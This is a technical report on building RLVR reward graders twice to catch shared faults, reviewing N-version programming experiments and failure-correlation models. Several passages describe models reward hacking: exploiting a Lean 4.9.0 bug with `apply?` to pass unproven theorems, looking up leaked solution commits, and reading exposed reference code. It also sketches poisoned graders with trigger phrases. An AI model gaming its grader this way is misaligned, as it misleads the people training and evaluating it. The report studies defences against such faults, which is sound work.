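# Independent re-implementation of reward graders and the problem of shared failures

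## What a reward grader does and why one would build it twice

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models using rewards assigned by a program rather than a person. It suits work that a machine can check, such as maths answers, code and formal proofs. Many papers call the program a verifier. This report calls it the grader, and calls the model in training the policy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term RLVR to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the model DeepSeek-R1. Most open reasoning models now depend on RLVR.

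Like other software, a grader has bugs, but during training the policy can learn to exploit them. One possible defence is independent re-implementation, in which separate builders write the same grader from the same description and someone compares the verdicts.

### One step of training

A simple example is a task with a short answer, such as finding three quarters of two thirds. The policy makes, say, eight attempts, called rollouts. The grader checks each one against the right answer, 1/2, and returns 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. The training algorithm then makes outputs like the rewarded ones more likely and the others less likely.

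In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the strength of the push on each rollout is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two rollouts in a group of eight earn a 1 and the rest earn a 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each rewarded rollout gets a push of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all eight rewards are equal, there is no push. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes training on 256 problems per step with 32 candidate proofs for each, which requires 8,192 verdicts per step. Nobody reads those by hand, and the grader is the only source of information in the loop about whether an output is right.

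### The parts of a maths grader

The grader for the fractions task sounds like one line of code. In practice it has six parts:

- The specification is the written description of what to accept and refuse. Does 0.5 count? Does an answer outside the required box count?
- The answer key holds the reference answer, here 1/2.
- The extraction code finds the final answer in a page of reasoning, usually by looking for a box or a phrase like "Final answer".
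- The comparison code decides whether the extracted answer equals the key.
- Extraction and comparison both lean on libraries, such as SymPy, which does algebra, or math-verify, a ready-made maths checker.
- The harness is everything around these: it passes the output in, enforces time limits and records the verdict. For coding tasks it also includes the sealed environment where the policy's program runs.

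All of these graders can fail. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) lists short, realistic mistakes in the extraction and comparison code: taking the first number anywhere in the output, overlooking two contradictory final answers, or setting a tolerance so loose that a nearby wrong value passes. Configuration alone can greatly change which answers a grader accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Xin that tested four configurations of widely used maths graders on mathematically equivalent rewrites of the reference answer. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9%. The audit also found a grader that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger, as a tolerance of one part in ten thousand would.

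A grader with correct code can still give wrong rewards if its answer key is wrong. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes a geometry problem whose correct answer was 24 but whose label rewarded 48. In the published transcript, the model repeatedly works out 24 but then answers 48. Anthropic's interpretability analysis supported the reading that the model had memorised the wrong answer. A second grader using the same key would also have rewarded 48.

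Harness faults are common in coding tasks. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes official test images for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, that still contained the future commits with the solution. A model in training could earn reward by looking them up. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports a similar leak. In one early run, models recovered exposed reference code in 12.33% of all rollouts on one family of tasks, and in 42.84% of the rollouts that earned reward. The comparison code worked correctly in both cases.

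### False accepts and false rejects

A grader can reward a wrong output, which is a false accept, or refuse a right one, which is a false reject. Which error is more common depends on what the grader checks. Rule-based maths graders mostly make false rejects. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. These were most often written in an unexpected language, format or notation. Unit tests mostly produce false accepts, since a program can pass every test and still fail on inputs the tests don't cover.

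Suppose one of the eight rollouts ends in 0.5 and the comparison code matches strings. That rollout gets −0.58, so the update pushes the policy away from a correct answer. The damage is usually limited, because other rollouts that wrote 1/2 still receive reward and the policy drifts towards the accepted format. If the grader rejects every right answer to a task, all eight rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the task. False rejects can also follow a pattern. *Avalon-M1* (2026) warns that when failed sessions return a 0 as though it were a grade, these zeros correlate with what the policy was doing, so they bias learning rather than adding noise.

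A false accept is a worse kind of error. The incorrect rollout gets the same +1.73 as a correct one, so the policy produces more like it, and the grader rewards those too.

How far this goes depends on whether the error is random. Let *a* be the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts and *b* the share of right outputs that it rejects. A wrong output receives an average reward of *a* and a right one receives 1 − *b*, so the gap between them is 1 − *a* − *b*. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, the gap is 0.7 instead of the 1 that a perfect grader would give, so learning is slower but moves in the same direction. This holds when the chance of an error doesn't depend on what the output looks like, which is what Gupta and Joshi mean by a random error.

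Errors in code are seldom random in that sense. A deterministic grader gives the same output the same verdict every time, so its mistakes depend on some property of the output or the task. Gupta and Joshi call a false accept exploitable when the policy can produce the triggering property often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, if a grader accepts any output that contains the right value, a policy that lists a hundred candidate fractions will often pass, and after a few passes training will favour listing. The error rate measured before training could be tiny because no early rollout contained a list. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, random errors mostly delayed learning, while exploitable ones led to plateaus or collapse.

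The reward curve does not help, since it rises in either case. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved a stronger result for a grader that makes no false rejects. They compared a world where every accepted output is right with one where the same grader accepts some wrong outputs. The rewards are the same in both, so the updates and logs follow the same distribution, and any monitor that reads only the training record, however detailed, raises its alarm equally often in each world. Telling the two worlds apart requires outside information about correctness, which Moya and colleagues get from audits that reveal the true label of some accepted outputs.

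I think this is the best reason to build a grader twice, though a second grader is a low-effort, imperfect audit that adds information only where its mistakes differ from the first one's.

### A grader bug at DeepSeek

Reward hacking can happen even in formal proof, which looks like the safest place for this kind of training. In 2025 a policy tricked a proof checker. Gupta and Joshi mention an earlier survey that presents RLVR as almost free of reward hacking, on the ground that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

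DeepSeek-Prover-V2 writes proofs in Lean, a language whose small core program, the kernel, checks each step. Ren and colleagues gave a proof a reward of 1 if it passed verification and 0 otherwise, and ran their experiments on Lean 4.9.0. In Lean, the placeholder `sorry` stands for a missing step, and the search command `apply?` leaves the same kind of hole when it finds nothing useful. Lean is supposed to warn about such holes, but Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, explains that when a proof combined `apply?` with a certain jump between type levels, Lean 4.9.0 gave no warning, never registered the theorem and never sent it to the kernel. A program that treated the lack of a warning as success would accept the proof. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, confirm the bug and count at least three affected proofs among those DeepSeek claimed.

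The evidence that training taught the trick is indirect. *LeanTree* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model beat its 671-billion-parameter one on some problems about cardinal numbers, and suggests that only the small model had learned the exploit. However, a search of DeepSeek's released solutions to the miniF2F benchmark found `apply?` in only one file, which is surprisingly rare for a command that could fake almost any step. It may be rare because the exploit needs the type jump.

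A second checker helped reveal the bug. In the forum thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, started by Jiang (2025), a reader noticed that two proofs printed in the paper seemed to prove nothing. Another participant ran the first proof through the Kimina Lean Server, a separately built checking service, which marked it as valid only with a `sorry`.

But a second checker helps only if it differs from the first in the component that is faulty. According to Rute, lean4checker alone would have missed the fault, because it replays exported proofs through the kernel and the bad theorem was never there to export. Although the Kimina server was written separately, it had the same faulty component. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes another proof by the 7-billion-parameter model that passed the server, including its scan for `sorry`, through the same Lean 4.9.0 bug.

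### Bugs and poison

DeepSeek's grader accepted empty proofs by accident, whereas a poisoned grader is one that somebody has deliberately altered to reward behaviour its owner does not want. For example, somebody could add a line to the fractions grader that returns 1 whenever the output contains a particular phrase, called the trigger.

The training algorithm treats both as the same thing, a false accept. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) offers some evidence on whether models can find flaws that researchers planted in their own test environments. Reading a planted solution file reliably raised models' win rates. Planted logic bugs gave mixed results, and some were too awkward to turn into a win.

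Honest bugs tend to occur where the task is hard or the specification is vague, so a second builder may well make the same mistakes. But an honest second builder has no reason to include an arbitrary trigger phrase. Rebuilding the grader should therefore protect better against poisoned code than against bugs, as long as the attacker has not also reached the second builder and the poison is not in something both graders use, such as the answer key.

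### N-version programming

In N-version programming, a software engineering method, N separate teams write a program from one specification, and all N versions run on the same input. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, credit the idea to Chen and Avizienis, who adapted it from the practice of running duplicate hardware.

Comparing two versions of a grader can flag possible errors. When one accepts a rollout and the other refuses it, at least one of them is wrong or the specification is unclear, and a person has to find out which. The comparison can run on stored rollouts without affecting the rewards. In Ray's experiments on 60 incorrect answers, math-verify accepted 10 that a stricter SymPy-based grader refused. In all 10, the right value appeared in the text but wasn't marked as the final answer. Ray treats this as a mismatch over what the graders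 should accept. The stricter grader also failed to parse more of the outputs.

With three or more versions of a grader, the majority result can serve as the reward, so a fault in one version does no harm as long as most versions are right. Training continues when the versions disagree, but unless someone logs the disagreements, the faulty version stays in use unnoticed.

Both uses assume that separate builders make errors independently. Suppose each version misjudges one output in a hundred, independently of the others. Two versions are then both wrong on one output in 10,000, and a majority of three is wrong on about three in 10,000. If the builders all make the same mistake, the extra versions don't help. Shared errors are also harder to detect in graders than in most software. Two programs that compute a number can give different wrong answers, and the disagreement reveals a problem. Two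 graders that return only 0 or 1 must agree when both are wrong about an output, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

Separately written programs do not, strictly speaking, fail independently. Knight and Leveson found in 1986 that such programs failed together far more often than expected by chance, and Ron and colleagues found the same for programs written by AI coding agents. A second implementation may still give some protection, but less than it would if failures were independent.

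No AI laboratory or supplier of training environments appears to have reported rebuilding its graders in this way. Gupta and Joshi's table of remedies lists stronger graders, audits of the data and hardened environments, but not separately rebuilt graders. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes other precautions, including grading code in a separate environment, having a model inspect submissions that pass, and checking whether near-identical submissions get different grades, which compares the grader with itself. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) hide the repository's history while the policy works and control network access from a process that the policy cannot modify. These measures protect the grader from the policy or catch some of the grader's mistakes afterwards, but none involves interpreting the specification a second time. The case for rebuilding graders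 therefore rests on evidence from elsewhere, chiefly experiments in which many programmers, and lately AI coding agents, wrote the same program.

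## What experiments with human programmers found

Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming in the late 1970s. They wanted separate teams to write the versions because, as Avizienis pointed out, copies of a single program contain the same faults and fail on the same input. Spare hardware does not have this weakness because identical circuits wear out at different times.

If versions fail independently, the chance that all N fail on the same input is roughly a single version's failure rate raised to the Nth power, so writing a few more programs would make such a failure far less likely.

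People drew practical conclusions from this arithmetic. Avizienis wrote in 1984 that combining versions that had not been through verification testing might both cut costs and raise reliability. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention a suggestion that projects could buy software by mail order from hobbyists. They also describe a common argument that testers can write a program twice, run both versions on many inputs and treat every agreement as a correct answer, which saves working out the answers by hand. Anyone who compares two reward graders and looks only at the disagreements relies on the same argument.

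Engineers were already running separately written programs side by side and comparing their outputs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold for a set time. Swedish State Railways ran paired programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the results differed. But nobody had properly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Researchers in two earlier experiments had assumed that they do and had treated agreement between versions as proof that both were right, so they could not have detected an error that both versions shared.

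### The launch interceptor experiment

Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The task came from an aerospace company's anti-missile system. The program takes up to 100 radar echoes, evaluates fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

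An earlier study at the Research Triangle Institute used the same problem and ran into ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson started from a rewritten version. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Students sent questions by email, and if a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, everyone got the answer. Rounding differences had looked like failures in the earlier study, so Knight and Leveson also gave the students a function for comparing real numbers.

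Each student got fifteen worked examples for debugging. Each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a common set would have filtered out faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, the gold version, which had already been through several million test cases. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 true-or-false results differed from the gold version's.

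The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the mean failure rate was 0.0007. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million such inputs correspond to about twenty years of operation.

Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. The number expected if versions failed independently can be calculated from the published failure counts. For example, version 3 failed on 2,297 inputs and version 22 on 9,656, so by chance they would fail together on about 0.002297 × 0.009656 × 1,000,000 = 22 inputs, but they did so on 52. Adding up this product for all 351 pairs, with a tiny correction for inputs on which three or more versions fail, gives about 127 inputs, roughly a tenth of the observed number.

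Knight and Leveson tested the difference with the statistic

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

where n is the number of inputs, P the predicted chance that more than one version fails on a given input, and K the number of inputs on which more than one did. They got z = 100.51. A value of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

Failures shared by three or more versions depart further from chance than failures shared by only two. If the versions failed independently, three or more would be expected to fail together on fewer than one of the million inputs. They did so on 704, including two on which eight of the 27 versions failed.

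The overlap also varied widely between pairs of programs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of those inputs. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. Version 24 failed 260 times, never on an input where any Virginia program failed. Someone who had version 8 and commissioned a second program might have received version 20, which was useless as a check on it, or version 24, which was close to ideal. They could not have told the two apart from the programs' individual failure rates.

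Knight and Leveson's counts of joint failures can also be used to estimate how much voting would have helped. In an average trio of the 27 programs, at least two fail together on about 37 inputs in a million. A single version fails on about 702 in a million, so voting cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 19. If the versions had failed independently, a trio would have failed on about one input in a million, and voting would have cut the rate by a factor of more than 600. Some trios would have done no better than their best version. Version 7, for example, failed on 71 inputs, and versions 12 and 14 also failed on all 71, so a vote among the three would have failed on them too.

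### The faults that the programs shared

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults. On a preliminary count, about half of the faults involved two or more programs.

Faults confined to one program were often slips. One programmer typed `y[i]` where `y[j]` belonged. The program still passed its 200 test cases, but the slip caused 1,297 failures in the million runs.

The shared faults were subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, but the cosine is almost flat near 0 and 180 degrees, so different angles can have cosines that look equal at limited precision. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but it made more than one version fail on the same input for only eight inputs, because the programs reached the borderline in different ways.

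Another shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can treat one point as the vertex of an angle and check whether the angle is zero. This works if the vertex is one of the two outer points. If it lies between the other two, the angle is 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot that case. One version failed 231 times because of this omission, and another failed 37 times. The first version also failed in all 37 of those cases.

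Knight and Leveson offered two explanations for why people who never spoke to each other made the same mistakes, and did not choose between them. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and when they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Alternatively, compilers and tests may catch people's individual mistakes but leave their shared misunderstandings. Both explanations could be true, and if the second is, shared faults make up a larger part of the remaining faults as the separate programs get better.

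Knight and Leveson believed that none of the shared faults came from an ambiguity, inconsistency or gap in the specification, any of which could have been fixed. In a 2026 exchange between engineers, reproduced in *N-version programming moves the goal posts* (Jones, 2026), one participant still attributes the launch interceptor faults to corner cases that nobody had specified. That explanation does not fit the straight-line fault, because the requirement was to detect three points on a line, and the points are on a line whichever of them is in the middle.

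In several other experiments, though, the specification was the main problem. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a German experiment in which three versions of a reactor shutdown program contained 104 faults, 12 of them from the specification. Acceptance testing removed mostly the other kind, so 10 of the 18 faults that remained were specification faults. In the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a version of another reactor protection program. Running the three versions against each other revealed seven faults, all caused by omissions or ambiguities in the requirements. Five of the seven appeared in only one version, because the teams had filled the gaps differently. A second builder can therefore expose a vague specification by interpreting it differently. A clearer specification would prevent faults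 like those in PODS, but it would not have stopped programmers from forgetting the 180-degree case.

### The dispute with Avizienis

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, attacked the study for several years. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The reply is angry, and Knight and Leveson chose which of their critics' passages to quote, but they quote them at length.

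Part of the disagreement was over what anyone had claimed. Avizienis had written that independent programming would give a "low probability" of similar errors, which is a weaker claim than statistical independence. Knight and Leveson replied that independence can be tested, unlike a low probability with no number attached, and that some practitioners were assuming independence when calculating reliability. Both positions seem fair, since the experiment refuted the assumption of independence used in those calculations, and Avizienis could consistently say that he had never needed so strong an assumption.

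Avizienis objected mainly to the method. He saw N-version programming as a rigorous process with rules for isolating the teams and recording their communication, and said the 1986 study had measured a "casual programming process" and its "classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the procedure Chen and Kelly had used, and that their programmers were if anything better isolated, since 3,000 miles separated some of them. All the correlated failures involved programs from both universities. Experience did not obviously help either. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional scientific programming wrote a version whose failures correlated with those of a version by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

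They also compared failure rates in their reply. The table lists these rates for the 1986 study, Chen's and Kelly's earlier experiments at UCLA, a later UCLA study with Honeywell, and a NASA-sponsored experiment at four universities.

| Experiment | Versions | Inputs | Mean failure rate, one version | Mean failure rate, three versions | Did failures look independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | No |
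| Chen | 7 | 32 | not reported | 0.10 | Not tested |
| Kelly | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 | Not tested |
| UCLA and Honeywell | 6 | 1,000 | not reported | not reported | Not tested |
| NASA | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | No |

The classroom programs were far more reliable than any UCLA programs with published failure rates. Knight and Leveson concede that the comparison with Kelly may be unfair because Kelly may have picked difficult inputs. Still, sloppy programs are an unlikely explanation for the 1986 result.

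Joseph called 200 acceptance tests far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed, but said the critics had misunderstood the tests' purpose, which was only to screen entries to the experiment after the students had tested their own programs. They also argued that if programmers tend to overlook a case, the people who write the tests will probably overlook it too. In a study with eight versions of another program, Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures.

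Joseph also disputed the definition of failure. Knight and Leveson counted a three-version system as failing whenever two versions failed on the same input, even if their wrong outputs differed. Joseph argued that a voter delivers a wrong result only when the wrong outputs are similar, and can otherwise detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed, since otherwise any program could be made perfectly reliable by having it abort every time. Kelly had called for voting on each of the 241 results separately, and doing so gave the same findings.

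Knight and Leveson clearly have the stronger argument for aircraft controls. Joseph's distinction would have some merit in training, because discarding a rollout on which the graders disagree does little harm. But the distinction requires outputs that can be wrong in different ways, and an accept-or-reject verdict can be wrong in only one way, so the stricter 1986 definition applies to graders.

The critics' best evidence was the UCLA and Honeywell study, in which six versions of a flight control program contained 82 faults before acceptance and only one identical pair. One of Knight and Leveson's two answers was that the UCLA researchers gave their programmers a 64-page specification that fixed the algorithms, many of the intermediate values and the points at which the versions would compare results. The launch interceptor specification was six pages long and left all of that open. The six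 UCLA designs were therefore close to identical, and comparing near-identical programs is a poor way to find the faults they share. The UCLA researchers had themselves concluded that they had overspecified part of the logic.

The other answer was that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults misses some joint failures. Many of the faults that caused joint failures in the launch interceptor programs looked unrelated, and some were in different parts of the programs.

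Avizienis even objected to the word "experiment", arguing that nobody could repeat the procedure. Knight and Leveson pointed out that they had published the specification and anyone was free to try. Ron and colleagues did so in 2026 with AI coding agents, and *reliability via n version programming* (2026) compares their results with the originals.

### The NASA experiment

The NASA study is the best answer to the complaint about method, partly because its team included people from both camps, Knight and Kelly. David Eckhardt of NASA's Langley Research Center led the team, which published *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* in 1991. Sixty programmers at four universities developed and certified twenty versions of an aerospace program that processes readings from redundant motion sensors, works out which sensors have failed and estimates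 acceleration from the rest. The development method was, according to the 1990 reply, close to the one that UCLA recommended, but the versions again did not fail independently.

Estimates of the benefit of voting differ. The reply gives failure rates of 0.006 for one version and 0.0002 for three, which would mean that voting cut the failure rate by a factor of about 30. Bishop reports a statistically unbiased estimate that the average trio was only four times better than a single version. Trios also varied widely. Bishop writes that 60% to 80% of them, depending on the operating mode, masked every failure, while a tenth of the rest cut the failure rate by 20% or less.

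Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, examined the NASA programs to find what the programmers had misunderstood. The instrument has sensors on four faces, and the program checks each of the six pairs of faces for consistency. One bad face normally causes the three checks that involve it to fail. Sometimes four checks fail, and the program must handle that too. Five versions, from three universities, did not handle it properly, generally because the programmers had assumed it would never happen.

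The five pieces of code had little in common. One program added up the failed checks face by face, so four failures gave a total of eight, but it had a case only for six. Two others treated four failed checks as a breakdown of the whole instrument. Another grouped four, five and six failures together and took no action on them. The last tested combinations of checks in a fixed order and was wrong in only three of the fifteen possible cases.

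The programmers shared a misconception, but their programs gave different wrong answers. Comparing the full outputs could have caught some of these errors, since some versions reported that the instrument was broken and others found no fault in it. This check isn't possible with a grader that returns only a verdict, because there is no fuller output to compare.

### Different faults that fail together

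Unrelated mistakes can also make programs fail on the same inputs. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the launch interceptor faults and found that some programmers had made equivalent logical errors. Other errors looked quite different but still produced correlated failures, because certain special inputs cause difficulty in several parts of the solution at once. The researchers concluded that minor changes to the development environment would probably do little to reduce the faults behind correlated failures, which was another reply to the critics.

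*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987), a follow-up, gives some idea of what these special inputs look like. Ammann and Knight took faulty launch interceptor programs, varied two input coordinates across a fine grid and held everything else fixed. The inputs that caused failure formed solid patches, with the program wrong at every grid point inside them. The patches differed enormously in size. For one fault, grid points 0.2 apart were close enough to map the patch, while for another they had to be a millionth apart.

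Random testing will almost never hit a patch that small, so the 1986 failure rates are of limited use for judging graders. Those rates are averages over random inputs, whereas training steers a policy towards any false accept it has found. A second grader that fails in the same patch gives no protection there, however low its average failure rate.

Bishop identified another source of joint failures in the PODS programs. With colleagues, Bishop modified early versions of the programs so that the team could switch individual faults on, and then measured, for each pair of faults, the ratio

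D = P(both fail) / (P(first fails) × P(second fails)).

D equals 1 when faults are independent. The measured values ranged from far below 1 to far above it. Most of the high values came from known problems in the requirements, but some pairs of apparently unrelated faults had almost the same high value, and it took some time to find out why.

The explanation was masking. Suppose a program outputs 1 if any of several conditions holds. If it miscalculates one condition as 1, the error is invisible unless all the others are 0. Two versions with unrelated mistakes of this kind will then fail on the same inputs, those whose correct output is 0. If the errors are independent inside the programs, D is about 1/P₀, where P₀ is the share of inputs whose correct output is 0. If P₀ is one in twenty, the visible failures coincide about twenty times as often as independence predicts.

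The launch interceptor program is full of such either-or conditions. Bishop estimates that masking could raise D there by a factor of ten to a hundred, and calls the program "something of a 'worst case'". This seriously qualifies Knight and Leveson's result, because the excess they found was about a factor of ten. But the assumption of independence still fails in general. The NASA program offers little scope for masking, and its versions still failed together, mostly because the programmers had misunderstood the specification or the problem.

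A maths grader that accepts an answer if any of several comparisons succeeds has the same either-or structure, so two such graders are likely to share some failures even if careful people build them separately.

The values of D below 1 are more encouraging. Bishop's team found faults that never coincided because one program erred only by outputting 1 and the other only by outputting 0. Similarly, if one grader errs only by accepting wrong answers and another only by rejecting right ones, they can never both be wrong about the same rollout, so every error by either shows up as a disagreement.

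### Whether several versions are worth the money

By the 1990s few people defended strict independence, and the argument had moved to cost. A team that can afford three programs could instead spend the whole budget on one very good program. Boeing put its effort into a single channel of software for the 777, while Airbus used several channels, at least in part. In 1997 Les Hatton compared the two strategies using data from existing systems. He concluded that using several versions was significantly better, that the advantage would probably grow, and that the case for it was strongest where failure is expensive.

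In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) agreed that diverse software was more reliable "on average" than a single version in the known experiments. That average gives limited assurance to a project that will build only one set of programs. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, they again found clear evidence of some increase in reliability.

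Others thought the increase too small to justify writing several versions. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) argues that N-version programming improves reliability, but by far too little to compete with other kinds of fault tolerance. The post cites a 2001 article by Lui Sha, who asked whether a team with a finite schedule should put its time into one implementation or divide it among three and vote, and concluded that one was almost always better.

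The argument about cost is weaker now. The launch interceptor programs ran from 327 to 1,004 lines, and the students spent an average of about 16 hours designing and coding and 27 hours debugging and testing. A grader's extraction and comparison code can be shorter than that, and AI coding agents can write another version with little human work.

Better development methods, the remedy that Avizienis wanted, seem to have helped. Lyu ran another experiment with Rockwell, using a revised version of the UCLA process. Bishop puts the faults that survived its full acceptance testing at about 0.05 per thousand lines, against around 3 for the launch interceptor programs. After the first round of testing, an average trio of versions was about 13 times better than a single version, or 58 times better counting the voting system's ability to correct a failing version. The critics were therefore right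 that discipline produces better programs with fewer shared faults. But the factor of 13 is lower than the factor of 19 that follows from the 1986 counts. The comparison is rough because the problems were different, but it suggests that the process improved the individual versions more than it improved the gain from combining them.

Meine van der Meulen and Miguel Revilla later studied programs that people had submitted to online programming contests. Most contestants have no contact with each other, and they submit enough programs to study many more pairs than the 351 available in 1986. When a correspondent summed up the older work as showing that all programmers make the same mistakes, Jones cited van der Meulen's thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, as a more nuanced analysis. The launch interceptor data do not support that summary either, since six of the 27 programs never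 failed and about half the faults each appeared in only one program.

For graders, comparing two versions to find faults may be more relevant than having versions vote. In a repeat of PODS, Bishop's team ran the versions against each other, investigated every disagreement and found 31 of 33 distinct faults. In a similar exercise with the launch interceptor programs, comparison found 18 of 27, the same number as more laborious methods. Bishop thinks differences in procedure explain part of the gap. In the launch interceptor exercise, a fault counted as found only if a majority vote identified the faulty program, so the researchers missed cases in which two wrong versions outvoted a correct one. The PODS team examined all three programs whenever any of them disagreed, and retested after each repair, which exposed faults that the repaired ones had hidden.

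Knight and Leveson wrote in 1986 that their result "does not mean that N-version programming does not work", only that its reliability may fall short of what independence predicts. Both large experiments that tested independence rejected it, and one of them had a prominent critic on the team. In the same experiments, voting still cut the average failure rate by a factor of between 4 and 30. Nobody can calculate that benefit from the failure rates of the separate programs alone, because it also depends on how often they fail on the same inputs.

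## How much a second version is worth

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why separately written programs fail together. It was published a year before Knight and Leveson's results, and its model can also be used to estimate what a second version adds.

The model starts from all the programs that a population of programmers might write for one specification, and treats commissioning a version as drawing one of them at random. For any input x, θ(x) is the share of these programs that fail on it, so if three in ten fail, θ(x) is 0.3. Later writers call θ the difficulty of the input.

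The chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a randomly chosen input is E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs.

Now draw two versions separately. On a given input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and since the builders had no contact, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The term E[θ]² is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent, and the variance of θ is the excess over that. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult. So when some inputs are harder than others, two versions will fail together more often than if their failures were independent, even if their builders never influenced each other.

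This happens because a failure is evidence about the input. If one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, which makes the other version more likely to fail too:

P(second fails, given that the first fails) = E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ].

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But because both coins are tossed under the same condition, they both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than 0.25, even though neither coin affects the other.

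Eckhardt and Lee thought that inputs were unlikely to be equally difficult in most applications. For a maths grader, equal difficulty would mean that builders are as likely to mishandle a plain integer as a union of intervals.

### Comparing and voting

Suppose 1% of rollouts are hard to grade, each grader errs on a hard rollout with probability θ = 0.3, and every grader handles the rest correctly. One grader then errs on 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 of all rollouts, and two graders err together on 0.01 × 0.3² = 0.0009. If their errors were independent across all rollouts, the joint error rate would be 0.003² = 0.000009, a hundred times lower.

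A majority vote of three graders is wrong when at least two of them are wrong. On a hard rollout the probability of this is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216, so the overall error rate is 0.00216. Adding two graders reduces the error rate by only 28%, whereas it would fall by a factor of more than 100 if the graders' errors were independent.

Comparing verdicts to detect errors works much better than taking a majority vote, because detection needs only one grader to be right, while a vote needs most of them to be. When the first grader is wrong, a second is right 70% of the time, and the disagreement exposes the error. With two extra graders, 91% of the first grader's errors are exposed.

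The table repeats the calculation for other values of θ on the hard 1%.

| θ on hard rollouts | Error rate of one grader | Share of its errors that a second grader exposes | Error rate of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 90% | 0.00028 |
| 0.3 | 0.003 | 70% | 0.00216 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 50% | 0.00500 |
| 0.7 | 0.007 | 30% | 0.00784 |

If most builders get an input wrong, voting makes the result worse. Eckhardt and Lee proved that a majority vote is on average at least as good as a single version if θ, the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input, never exceeds 0.5. They also constructed a case in which seven versions did best and adding more raised the failure rate.

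They had no data for estimating θ, so they worked through a distribution they considered reasonable, in which about 99% of inputs cause no failures and θ is at most 0.1 on the rest. A vote among five versions cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100, whereas it would have cut it by more than 100,000 if the versions failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took seventeen versions, compared with five under independence.

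Knight and Leveson's programs were closer to this milder case. A trio fails whenever two of its versions fail together, and their trios failed, on average, about one-nineteenth as often as a single version. Comparing a version with a second one would therefore have exposed about 95% or more of its failures.

In the example with θ = 0.3, two graders disagree on 0.42% of rollouts, counting errors by either one. With 8,192 verdicts per training step, as in DeepSeek-Prover-V2's setup, someone would have to investigate about 34 disagreements at each step, and about seven shared errors would still go unnoticed.

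These figures are averages over all the pairs of graders that someone might commission. The 70% could mean that any second grader exposes about 70% of the first one's errors. It could also mean that seven in ten second graders expose every error and the other three expose none, which would happen if the hard rollouts all involved a single trap that three in ten builders fall into every time. Someone who has bought only one second grader can't tell from the model which they have. Littlewood and colleagues therefore treat such averages as guidance for early design decisions.

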